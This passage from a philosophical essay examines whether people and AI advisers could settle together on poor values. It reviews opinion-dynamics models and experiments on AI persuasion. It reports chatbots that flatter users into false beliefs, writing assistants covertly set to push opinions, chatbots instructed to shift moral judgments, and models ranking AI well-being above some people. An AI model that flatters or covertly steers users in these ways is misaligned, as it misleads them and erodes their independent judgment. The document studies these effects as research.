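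Everyone reached an equilibrium, but rarely the same one. Unless the ten people had a lot in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Even the best result for communities whose members started from different principles was worse than the worst result for communities with a shared starting principle.

To get good results, Baumgaertner and Lassiter had to make people alike in many ways at once. In the most favourable runs, everyone:

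- started from the same principle;
- had the same tendencies when an intuition and a principle clashed;
- ranked the features of cases in the same order of importance;
- had intuitions about the same number of cases;
- considered the cases in the same order.

Communities like this often finished with few equilibria, and sometimes with only one, but even then agreement was not guaranteed. A person who usually changes her central case will occasionally do something else. Because of path dependence, one such choice can lead her down a different path from a neighbour who started in the same place.

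The more cases people had intuitions about, the more equilibria the community ended up with, because every clash between an intuition and a principle is another point where people can diverge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the intuitions a common pattern, as if every lie that struck people as wrong harmed the listener. This reduced the number of equilibria only when people had intuitions about at most about a tenth of the cases.

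BonJour expected a steady supply of observations to break up false systems and leave few rivals. In this model, more moral reactions left more rivals. This result depends partly on the model's design, because nobody can reopen a decided case and so early accidents become permanent. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge that rules guaranteeing each person an equilibrium can make it harder for the group to share one. If people could change their minds about old cases, they might recover from some of the accidents, or they might never settle.

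Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider the conditions most favourable to agreement very unlikely in real life. An AI assistant that millions of people consult could bring some of them about. It might start everyone from similar principles, bring up the same examples in much the same order and draw attention to the same features. People would then agree more often, whether or not their shared values were better than the alternatives.

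### Agreement on a single value

People with incompatible value systems can still share particular values. Rawls relied on this in *Political Liberalism* (1993), hoping that citizens with different moral and religious outlooks could each find their own reasons within those outlooks to accept the same conception of justice. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both support freedom of worship, the Catholic out of respect for conscience and the utilitarian because persecution causes misery.

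In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) used a version of Beisbart and colleagues' model to study when this is likely. Each simulated society had four moral outlooks, twelve judgments about particular cases and one political conception of justice. An outlook might imply the political conception, contradict it or have no bearing on it. Lohse also allowed two other logical connections, though these may never hold between real outlooks and real conceptions of justice. Citizens started with random judgments about the twelve cases and revised their views one sentence at a time.

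Across 70,000 runs, citizens accepted the political conception 34.7% of the time on average. Acceptance averaged 33.5% in societies where none of the outlooks implied the conception and 74.5% where all four did. Acceptance fell when outlooks contradicted the conception, as one would expect, but it also fell when they were neutral toward it. When all four outlooks were neutral, nobody accepted it.

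The result for neutral outlooks follows closely from the set-up. Citizens began with no political judgments, so an outlook that did not address politics gave them no reason to accept any conception of justice. Lohse suggests adding political judgments to the starting commitments, which might let them accept the conception on its own merits. The percentages describe single citizens, so the chance that a whole society agrees could be much lower.

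Freivogel varied the judgments people start from. Lohse's study adds a second way to change where people end up, which is to vary the arguments that connect one belief to another. An AI adviser can affect both. Without changing a woman's judgments about particular cases, it might persuade her that her religion implies a certain view of justice, and she could then come to accept that view.

### How far the results carry

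In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model over a wide range of weights and starting points. Full equilibria made up a rather small share of the end points, according to the report's *Summary*. The exact percentages are not very informative, because the model's behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. Freivogel and Cacean declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

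*General Ensemble Properties* gives a figure that seems to conflict with Freivogel's earlier work. In 58% of set-ups, more than one position tied for the highest score. The average number of top-scoring positions was about five, although the number varied enormously. Freivogel had found a unique result in 77% of the runs that reached a full equilibrium. The two studies counted different things. The 77% covers only full equilibria that a simulated person reached, using weights that Freivogel chose because they often produce full equilibria. The 58% covers every position with the top score, whether or not anyone could reach it by reflecting, and averages over many weights. So ties are common in the model, but many of them may never matter to anyone.

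Freivogel and Cacean also found that a low weight on faithfulness leaves the tied positions further apart and further from where the person began. Someone who gives little weight to her initial judgments can correct more of her mistakes, but she can also end up with values far from her original ones without lowering her score.

All these topics are very small. Freivogel and Cacean used six to nine sentences, not counting negations, and warn against extending their results to larger topics. A reconstruction of one well-known article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, which gives about 850 billion sets of commitments to compare at a single step. Freivogel expects unique results to be rarer in realistic cases because more sentences leave more room for ties. That seems likely, but nobody has run the calculation. However, real moral arguments might be more tightly connected than random ones,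 which could rule out more positions.

The simulated people differ from real ones in other ways that could reduce the number of end points. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, every commitment counts equally, however confident the person is in it, and none has any support of its own. Coherentists may accept this, but many moral philosophers think some judgments deserve more trust than others. The list of sentences is also fixed, so nobody learns anything new. An equilibrium that is stable in the model might change if people discovered, for example, that fish feel pain.

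The largest omission is interaction. The simulated people never talk to each other or to an AI system that learns from them. Freivogel leaves open whether contact would produce more consensus or more polarisation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that contact would help people converge, especially if some of them had a lot of influence. They compare this to judges following precedent and to a teacher telling students which answer to a thought experiment most philosophers accept. A widely used AI adviser could have more influence than any judge or teacher. If everyone followed its lead, the community might well settle in one equilibrium, and which one would depend on the adviser's initial values.

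## How people and AI could settle in the wrong place together

The simulated people in these studies had no AI system learning from them. Premise 2 is that, with such a system, people and AI could settle together on values far from those that people would have reached through unassisted reflection. Two mathematical models describe how this might happen. In the first, an assistant pulls its user back towards the values she used to hold. In the second, an AI system repeats people's own opinions to them, and they mistake the repetition for new evidence.

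### Chasing a moving target

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, treat values as positions on numerical scales. One scale might measure how much people think grown children should do for their elderly parents. For a particular woman:

- V is her present position on the scale.
- M is her assistant's estimate of her position, which it forms from her past values and uses when it advises her.
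- E, the environment, is the position that would serve her best in the society she lives in.

E can move as people's circumstances change. Five children could share the work of caring for their father at home, but an only child with a full-time job may need a different view of what she owes her father.

At every step, V and M change according to two equations:

Change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Change in M = λ(V − M)

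Here α is the AI's influence on her, w is how fast she learns from the environment, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. The full simulation has a thousand user-AI pairs, 60 scales, influence between neighbours and random changes of mind, but the main result follows from these two equations alone.

Suppose E moves in one direction at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's estimate moves only because the woman is ahead of it, so λ times the gap between them must equal v. She moves because E is ahead of her, but the assistant holds her back, so she trails further behind E than she otherwise would. The solution is:

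Gap between user and AI = v/λ

User's error (her distance from E) = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

The table applies these formulas with a learning rate of 0.1 for the AI and 0.05 for the user, and an environment that moves 0.002 per step.

| AI influence (α) | User's error | AI's error | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Raising the AI's influence, α, from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the user's error but does not change the gap between the user and the AI, because the formula for the gap does not include α. A developer who tested only how well the assistant matched its user would get the same good result in every row.

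Talking to other people does not fix this. Tomašev and colleagues prove that if E is the same for everyone, social influence cannot change the path of the population's average values. Conversation reduces the differences between people, but here everyone lags in the same direction.

If E stops moving, the pair catch up for any positive rates, though it can take a long time. After a sudden jump in E, the equations imply that the remaining error eventually halves about every 14 steps without AI influence, every 32 steps with an influence of 0.1, and every 89 steps with 0.5. By these figures, a population with an influence of 0.5 still catches up, but slowly. Tomašev and colleagues describe such a simulated population as trapped after a large jump, but their run ended 120 steps after the jump.

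### The trust trap

In the trust trap, people keep using an assistant that holds them back, because it still matches them. The chance that someone uses her assistant is exp(−γ × gap²), where γ measures how strongly a mismatch discourages her from using it. With γ at its default of 5 and a gap of 0.02, the chance is 99.8%, whether her error is 0.08 or 0.24.

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, can hide even a large mismatch. Tomašev and colleagues represent it with an index s between 0 and 1, and multiply the exponent by 1 − s. If the gap is 0.5, a user who sees it clearly consults her assistant 29% of the time, but with s at 0.9 she consults it 88% of the time. Sycophancy matters most after a sudden change, when the assistant's picture of her is badly out of date. When E moves slowly, the gap is too small to discourage use, so the trap can occur without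 sycophancy.

"Trap" is a strong word for what the equations contain. The chance of use does not appear in the equation for V, so in the model, an assistant's pull on a woman would be just as strong after she stopped consulting it. The model gives a reason to expect people to keep using their assistants, but we cannot use it to estimate how quickly they would recover if they quit.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing the AI's influence whenever the user's error grows, and having the AI update its estimate faster. Both measures work in their simulations but require someone to know the error, and therefore E. The researchers acknowledge that in practice developers would have to rely on indirect signals.

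### With nothing outside to learn from

As long as the woman learns something from E, she and her assistant will follow it, however slowly. What if she learns nothing from it? Tomašev and colleagues assume positive rates in their proof and do not work out this case. The calculation below is therefore not theirs, although it uses their equations. Setting w to zero leaves:

Change in V = α(M − V)

Change in M = λ(V − M)

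Both changes are zero whenever V = M. So every point at which user and assistant agree is an equilibrium, wherever on the scale it lies. To find the one they reach, notice that the quantity λV + αM never changes, because any increase in one term exactly cancels a decrease in the other. Since V and M are equal at the end, both must equal:

(λ × V0 + α × M0) / (λ + α)

V0 and M0 are the starting values. Suppose the woman starts at 0 and her assistant at 1, perhaps because its training left it with a different view. The AI's influence is 0.3 and its learning rate is 0.1.

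| Step | User (V) | Assistant (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

They settle at 0.75. If the assistant had started at −1, they would have settled at −0.75, and if the two rates had been swapped, at 0.25. In each case they would agree completely and have no tendency to move. This is a simple version of the alternative coherent systems objection, but it leaves out coherence, because a single number cannot be coherent or incoherent. The simulations of reflective equilibrium did include coherence, and they produced many coherent end points for most sets of arguments.

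If something shifts the pair's values, nothing brings them back. Suppose a bad week moves the woman's values by 0.2. She and her assistant will soon agree again, but at a point 0.05 from where they were, and they will stay there. A long series of such weeks could move them anywhere, and they would remain close together throughout.

With more people, this becomes a standard model of opinion that Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reports that under mild conditions they all converge on one belief. It also describes Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson's result that a large group will come very close to the truth if people's first guesses scatter around it and nobody has too many connections. An AI adviser that everyone consults would have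 more connections than anyone else.

The starting point can matter just as much when the user is a perfect reasoner. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but assumes her chatbot is impartial. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot replies with evidence. When the chatbot always chose whatever best supported her latest opinion, true or not, she became at least 99% sure of the false claim in half the conversations. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Which claim she ended up believing when the chatbot was sycophantic depended on the opinion she had voiced first.

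Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose truths that suited the user. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot could still mislead her.

Nearly everyone learns something from the world, but the amount could become very small. The equations suggest several ways this might happen.

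An assistant could change what its user sees of the world. Tomašev and colleagues consider a user who sees a blend of the real environment and her assistant's picture of her values. With the default settings, her error rises from 0.08 to 0.18 if half of what she sees comes from the assistant. If nine tenths comes from the assistant, her error rises to 0.98, almost half the length of a scale from −1 to 1. The gap between her and the assistant is still 0.02.

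The environment could also start to follow people's values. Laws and institutions do this to some extent, and in an extension of the model it slows everything down. Suppose institutions adjust to people as fast as people learn from the environment. Then E moves at a third of its original speed if the AI's influence is 0.1, and at a seventh if it is 0.5. In the second case the user's error falls from 0.24 to 0.034, but only because E has slowed down. If E did nothing but follow people, any point where V, M and E coincided would be an equilibrium, because people would be learning from an environment that only reflected the values they already held.

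A developer can keep a user and an assistant from settling on arbitrary values by training the assistant towards a fixed set. With no input from the environment, the two will then always end up at the developer's values, wherever they started. This outcome is predictable, but it is good only if the developer chose good values.

Even a little outside input eventually changes the result. If the woman who settled at 0.75 also learned from E at a rate of 0.001, she would get there, but halving the remaining distance would take about 2,800 steps. For most of that time, anyone studying her would think she had settled.

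### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues wanted to know what happens to people's confidence, which does not feature in the DeepMind model at all. In their model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number, such as the height of a tower. Each round goes as follows:

1. Everyone takes a measurement, which is slightly off, and averages it with all their own earlier ones. This average is their private estimate.
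2. The AI collects everyone's overall beliefs, along with how confident they are, and combines them.
3. Everyone combines the AI's answer with their private estimate to form a new overall belief.

The double counting happens in step 3, because the AI's answer already contains the beliefs that people gave it a round earlier. Economists call this failure to account for repetition *persuasion bias*. According to *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013), experiments suggest that persuasion bias is a better description than perfect reasoning of how people learn from one another.

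Whether the process gets out of hand depends on trust. Let N be the number of agents, counting the AI. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight λ1, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ2. A weight of 1 means taking the other party's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. These weights have nothing to do with the learning rate λ in the DeepMind model. One trip round the loop, from the people to the AI and back, multiplies the confidence in circulation by (N − 1)λ1λ2. The threshold is therefore:

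(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

Everyone's overall belief converges on the truth if the weights that people and the AI give each other's beliefs are at or below a threshold, but the probability of this is zero above it. With a hundred people and one AI, the threshold is a weight of 0.1 on each side. If both weights are 0.11, confidence is multiplied by 1.21 each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back. Confidence then grows exponentially, while real evidence grows by only one measurement per person per round. New measurements soon make no difference, so the belief freezes.

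The theorem's printed formula mistakenly uses the symbol for private estimates, which are averages of independent measurements and so always converge on the truth. The proof defines the error in terms of overall beliefs, which Qiu and colleagues call aggregate beliefs, and the theorem makes sense only for those. On the correct reading, everyone's private estimate is almost perfect after enough rounds, but everyone ignores it.

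Having many users doesn't by itself make the threshold easy to cross. With a million users, tiny weights would be enough, but only if the AI adds up their confidence as if each user were independent evidence. If it averages their confidence, λ1 is one divided by the number of users. The product is then λ2, and the loop runs away only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. So a lot depends on how AI systems combine what they learn from many users, which the model doesn't specify.

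The two models also suggest different remedies. In the DeepMind model, an assistant that learns faster from its user does less harm because it no longer holds her to outdated values. In the Lock-in model, an AI that gives more weight to its users brings the group closer to the threshold. Both models could be right, since they describe different problems. A developer who made assistants more responsive to users might reduce the harm from outdated values but worsen the problem of unearned confidence.

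### How far from the truth?

Premise 2 requires people to end up *far* from where they would otherwise have gone. The theorem does not prove this, because it defines a belief as false if it is off by any amount. In the model, the frozen belief is a weighted average of everyone's measurements, with the earliest counting most. If a hundred people measure a tower's height independently, even their early measurements contain plenty of information, so the average may be very close to the true height when people stop learning.

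The consensus is worse if the early opinions are few or share a bias. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) describes a model in which people form opinions one after another and take earlier opinions too much at face value, so the first few opinions have too much influence on the eventual consensus. Moral opinions often share a bias because people who grow up in the same place at the same time tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their opinions does not remove the mistakes they all make.

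*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) offers a third model, which calculates how far AI moves the point where a population's opinions settle. It builds on Friedkin and Johnsen's model, in which people keep giving some weight to their first opinions. The AI shifts the opinions people express to one another towards a position of its own. Suppose everyone starts at 0 and gives their first opinion a weight of 20%, and the AI shifts each message a tenth of the way towards 1. Without the AI, they would stay at 0. With it, the formula puts them at about 0.29, nearly three times the shift in any one message, because people pass on opinions that the AI has already moved. This illustrates how small, repeated influences can add up to a large distance, though it is not joint drift, because the AI's own position never changes.

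### A hundred language models

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with opinions expressed in words, since political opinions differ from measurements of a tower. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play a hundred people with views on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The same model played an authority on the topic, whose opinions actually came from the group. In each round, every simulated person consulted the authority and then restated their belief in fewer than ten words.

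On all four topics, opinions converged and ended near one extreme. The average opinion about Ginsburg began close to the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9. Some simulated people changed sides. For example, several who had feared that a shrinking population would stifle innovation came to think it would benefit future generations.

The set-up encouraged this outcome. The instructions described the authority as an expert and specified how much the simulated people should trust it. They also required an unambiguous stance and ruled out replying that the issue was complex, which may help explain why opinions ended near the extremes. No new facts about Ginsburg arrived during the 200 rounds, so nothing could reverse the group's drift. This makes the simulation closer to the case with no outside input than to the tower. It shows that the loop can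 shift a group's opinions substantially on a question of value, at least if its members are language models instructed to defer. Experiments on people are better evidence of how far people defer.

### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured diversity because they could not measure lock-in directly. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and a program arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts near each other. A set of messages scores close to 1 if its concepts are scattered across the whole tree, and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

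The first hypothesis was that diversity would fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4, but the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts rose among those using the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and his co-workers suggest that users may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but they do not think this explains the difference for value-laden concepts.

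The second hypothesis was that the trend in diversity would turn downwards whenever a new version of a model replaced an old one, since the new version would have learned from more recent human data. Most other influences on what people talk about change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of the switch would suggest that the new model played a part. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. Two of these results held up reasonably well under other measures of diversity. The third, for a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo, mostly lost its statistical significance, and on one measure diversity rose.

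They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced the diversity of a person's concepts, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways, any of which might change what people use it for. The diversity of concepts in people's messages also doesn't directly measure their values. If a man asks a chatbot about abortion and immigration one month, and only about immigration the next, his questions have become less diverse, but he hasn't changed his mind about anything. And if people's values did converge, they might be converging on better ones. The WildChat results can support the more modest idea that updates to a model affect what its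 users write, which is one part of the loop.

### What the models count as right

Each model includes a standard for judging where people end up. For Qiu and colleagues, it is the true value of the quantity that everyone is trying to measure. Their theorem applies well to a question such as how many hens die in transport each year, but it is harder to apply to whether those deaths matter. Even if that question has a true answer, the model requires each person to keep receiving independent measurements of it that are correct on average. Few philosophers would say that conscience provides such measurements. Without them, a loop above the threshold still multiplies whatever confidence people started with.

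Tomašev and colleagues measure values against E, the set of values that works best under present conditions. They say their model cannot distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. In a country sliding into dictatorship, the values that best suit its conditions are increasingly those of an obedient subject. If a man's assistant keeps reminding him of his old belief in free speech, he will fall further behind E. In the model, this counts as a growing error, though many people would say the assistant was doing him a service.

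So both models support premise 2 as a claim about what could happen. People and AI can agree, stop changing and still be far from a standard outside them both. But neither model's standard is moral truth, and it is harder to say what could play the same role in ethics. Askham, where people think it shameful to marry or vote without consulting an AI adviser, might even do well by the DeepMind model's standard. After forty years, its hospitals, courts and families all expect people to consult an adviser first, so the values that best suit life in Askham may be the ones its people already have.

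## What experiments show about AI's effect on human values

Both mathematical models assume that an AI system can shift what its users value. Since 2023, researchers have tested this on thousands of people. Most experiments include a control group that used no AI or a different kind, so researchers can estimate how different people's values would have been without the AI being tested, at least over a few minutes or weeks.

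### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to generate text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad.

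People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Accepting suggestions to finish sooner would not by itself explain this difference in opinion. The effects were conventionally small, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers) of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Even when the assistant contradicted people's own opinion, only 30% of them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

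These conditions favoured the assistant, because it was strongly one-sided, few people have entrenched views on the topic, and the researchers measured opinions in the same session. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments by a team including Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty, and people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's. Scientific American reports that this happened even among people who used none of the suggested text, so people were not just coming to believe what they had written.

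### Changing moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments, which are closer to values than opinions about social media are. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, they asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale. In one story, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. The participants then discussed four stories with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

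When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four stories barely changed. People found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they did not realise one of them was trying to influence them.

The chatbot argued for leniency whenever someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness whenever it was below 5, so it always pushed people towards the middle. This is a possible problem because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The control stories would not reveal this tendency, because their first ratings averaged close to 5. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out as the explanation for the change in ratings, but a larger study in which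 the chatbot sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would be more convincing. Participants' views on punishment also changed less consistently than their views on immorality, whereas someone who had really come to see nepotism as less wrong might be expected to want less punishment for it.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley problem after a language model argued against that judgment. The share was about the same for the switch and footbridge versions. One reversal can matter a good deal. In Freivogel's trolley example, a woman who gives up her judgment about the switch ends in a different equilibrium from one who keeps it.

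However, in an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. This is only partly reassuring, since Teng and colleagues' chatbot could argue persuasively in either direction. Warnings have had mixed results. Teng and colleagues note that biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes even after a warning, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning before a political conversation gave some protection.

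### Assistants that agree too much

People are more likely to encounter an assistant that flatters them than one instructed to change their minds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the study, 800 people also discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

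The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so part of this gap may come from the disapproving one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and neutral AIs in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, and were no worse at seeing the other side, than those who had talked to a neutral one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, disapproval may have increased participants' willingness to apologise as much as flattery reduced it.

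Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those assigned an AI talked to it every other day. Users of the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family, though they spent no less time with other people. Their intellectual humility did not change. The trial gives little evidence that flattery changed what people valued, but flattery may have made them less inclined to consult people who might disagree with them.

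### When people's values stay put

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they pledged £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice was weak, so the study does not rule out a small effect.

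In this experiment it was the model that adapted. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised people, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that a model's answers depend on the person it is talking to as well as on the model.

People's values may also shift and then return. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges basic values in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. While people used a language model to help write advice, their priorities moved towards self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. This shift had disappeared by the next task. People also did not become more alike, because each person's advice followed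 their own conversation with the model.

A temporary shift in values can still affect a decision someone makes while it lasts. People in Askham consult an adviser before every important choice, so they might make all of those choices under the adviser's influence and hold quite different values in between.

Personalisation did not have a dramatic effect in a trial by Akbulut and colleagues, although Qiu and colleagues feared that personalised assistants would create many small echo chambers. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, a profile of them from a survey, or no information about them. How close people felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The trial did not measure moral values.

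### A feedback loop in the laboratory

In these experiments, people respond to a model that stays the same. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, also trained an AI on people's answers. Fifty participants looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and said whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers and showed its judgments to new participants, who each time gave their own answer before seeing the network's.

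| Stage | Groups judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First participants | 53% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65% |
| New participants before seeing the network's answers | 50% |
| New participants in their last round with the network | 61% |

The new participants had learned the network's bias, which did not happen when other people took the network's place. Participants also changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

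The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias towards "sad", it showed the same 3% bias. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it classified every group as sad. The random answers contained no pattern to learn, so the network could match them most often by always giving the more common one. People's moral judgments are often inconsistent too, so a model trained on them might amplify a small bias in the same way. But this network was a simple image classifier, and the experiment did not test moral judgments.

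Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were white men. People who saw some of these pictures became more likely to pick a white man from a set of faces as the probable financial manager.

The influence can also be good. In another of their tasks, people estimated how many moving dots were going to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) reports that AI descriptions of people could strengthen or reverse users' gender stereotypes, depending on how the descriptions were slanted. Anyone can check which influence was good for the faces and the dots by counting, but no such count can show whether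 Larkmoor's advisers have made people better judges of how to treat a hen.

### How people's views return to the models

The AI in Glickman and Sharot's experiment learned from people once, but commercial models can learn from people repeatedly, for example through ratings. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality than the others and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Training models to earn high ratings will therefore tend to make them more agreeable.

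People's reactions seem to have changed an AI model at least once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Users passed on a liking for approval rather than a considered moral view.

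A model trained on its developer's statement of values can also influence the next version of that statement, which then shapes the model's successor. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a long document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. While preparing the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Claude also helps turn the document into training data, for instance by ranking possible answers.

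Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that Claude's approval of the document is not strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it helped produce that approval. The company says it particularly wants to know where Claude disagrees. This is sensible because disagreement is harder to attribute to the training, but Claude will disagree less if the training works well.

### Do more coherent models have better values?

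*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against a hope coherentists might have, that AI systems' values will become more acceptable as the systems become more coherent. The researchers asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They looked for a set of numbers, one for each outcome, that would predict the choices. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such numbers exist. The more capable the model, the better a single set of numbers fitted its choices.

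GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth much more than lives in others, and some models ranked the well-being of AI systems above that of some people. Training a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly changed its preferences, so it could have had different ones.

This kind of coherence requires only that a model rank outcomes consistently, which it can do even if no part of its ranking explains or supports another. A defender of reflective equilibrium could also object that nobody asked these models to reconsider a ranking that conflicted with their general principles, such as the equal worth of human lives. The findings therefore count against the idea that consistent preferences lead to acceptable ones, but count less strongly against the idea that the richer coherence BonJour and Rawls had in mind would do so.

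Later work also raises doubts about how stable such preferences are. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) took everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and varied the wording, the narrator's point of view and the required answer format while keeping the moral conflict the same. It found that the models' verdicts were fragile. Similarly, in Maier and colleagues' study, ChatGPT gave everything to charity when asked directly but recommended that users give about a third of that. A model may therefore answer one kind of question coherently and still give different answers in the conversations that influence people.

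### Influence without an equilibrium

Some of the most durable effects on record are improvements. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. These were factual beliefs, but values often depend on facts. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side while an AI set out the counterarguments immediately gained empathy for their opponents. Other dialogue designs had different effects, so talking to an AI was not enough by itself.

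No study has followed a population to an equilibrium. To observe what premise 2 describes, researchers would have to follow people while developers repeatedly retrained the models on those people's changed views, until the views stopped changing. They would also have to check whether the resulting values were coherent, whereas existing experiments measure a few judgments at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial lasted three weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, in which people talk to an AI every day, but it examines whether they come to prefer AI to human company.

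Existing evidence suggests that people and AI influence each other and that this influence can feed back over a few turns. This makes joint drift more plausible but doesn't show that it has happened. A longer study would have trouble finding a control group, because so many people already use chatbots or read text that chatbots helped write.

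## Is unassisted reflection the right point of comparison?

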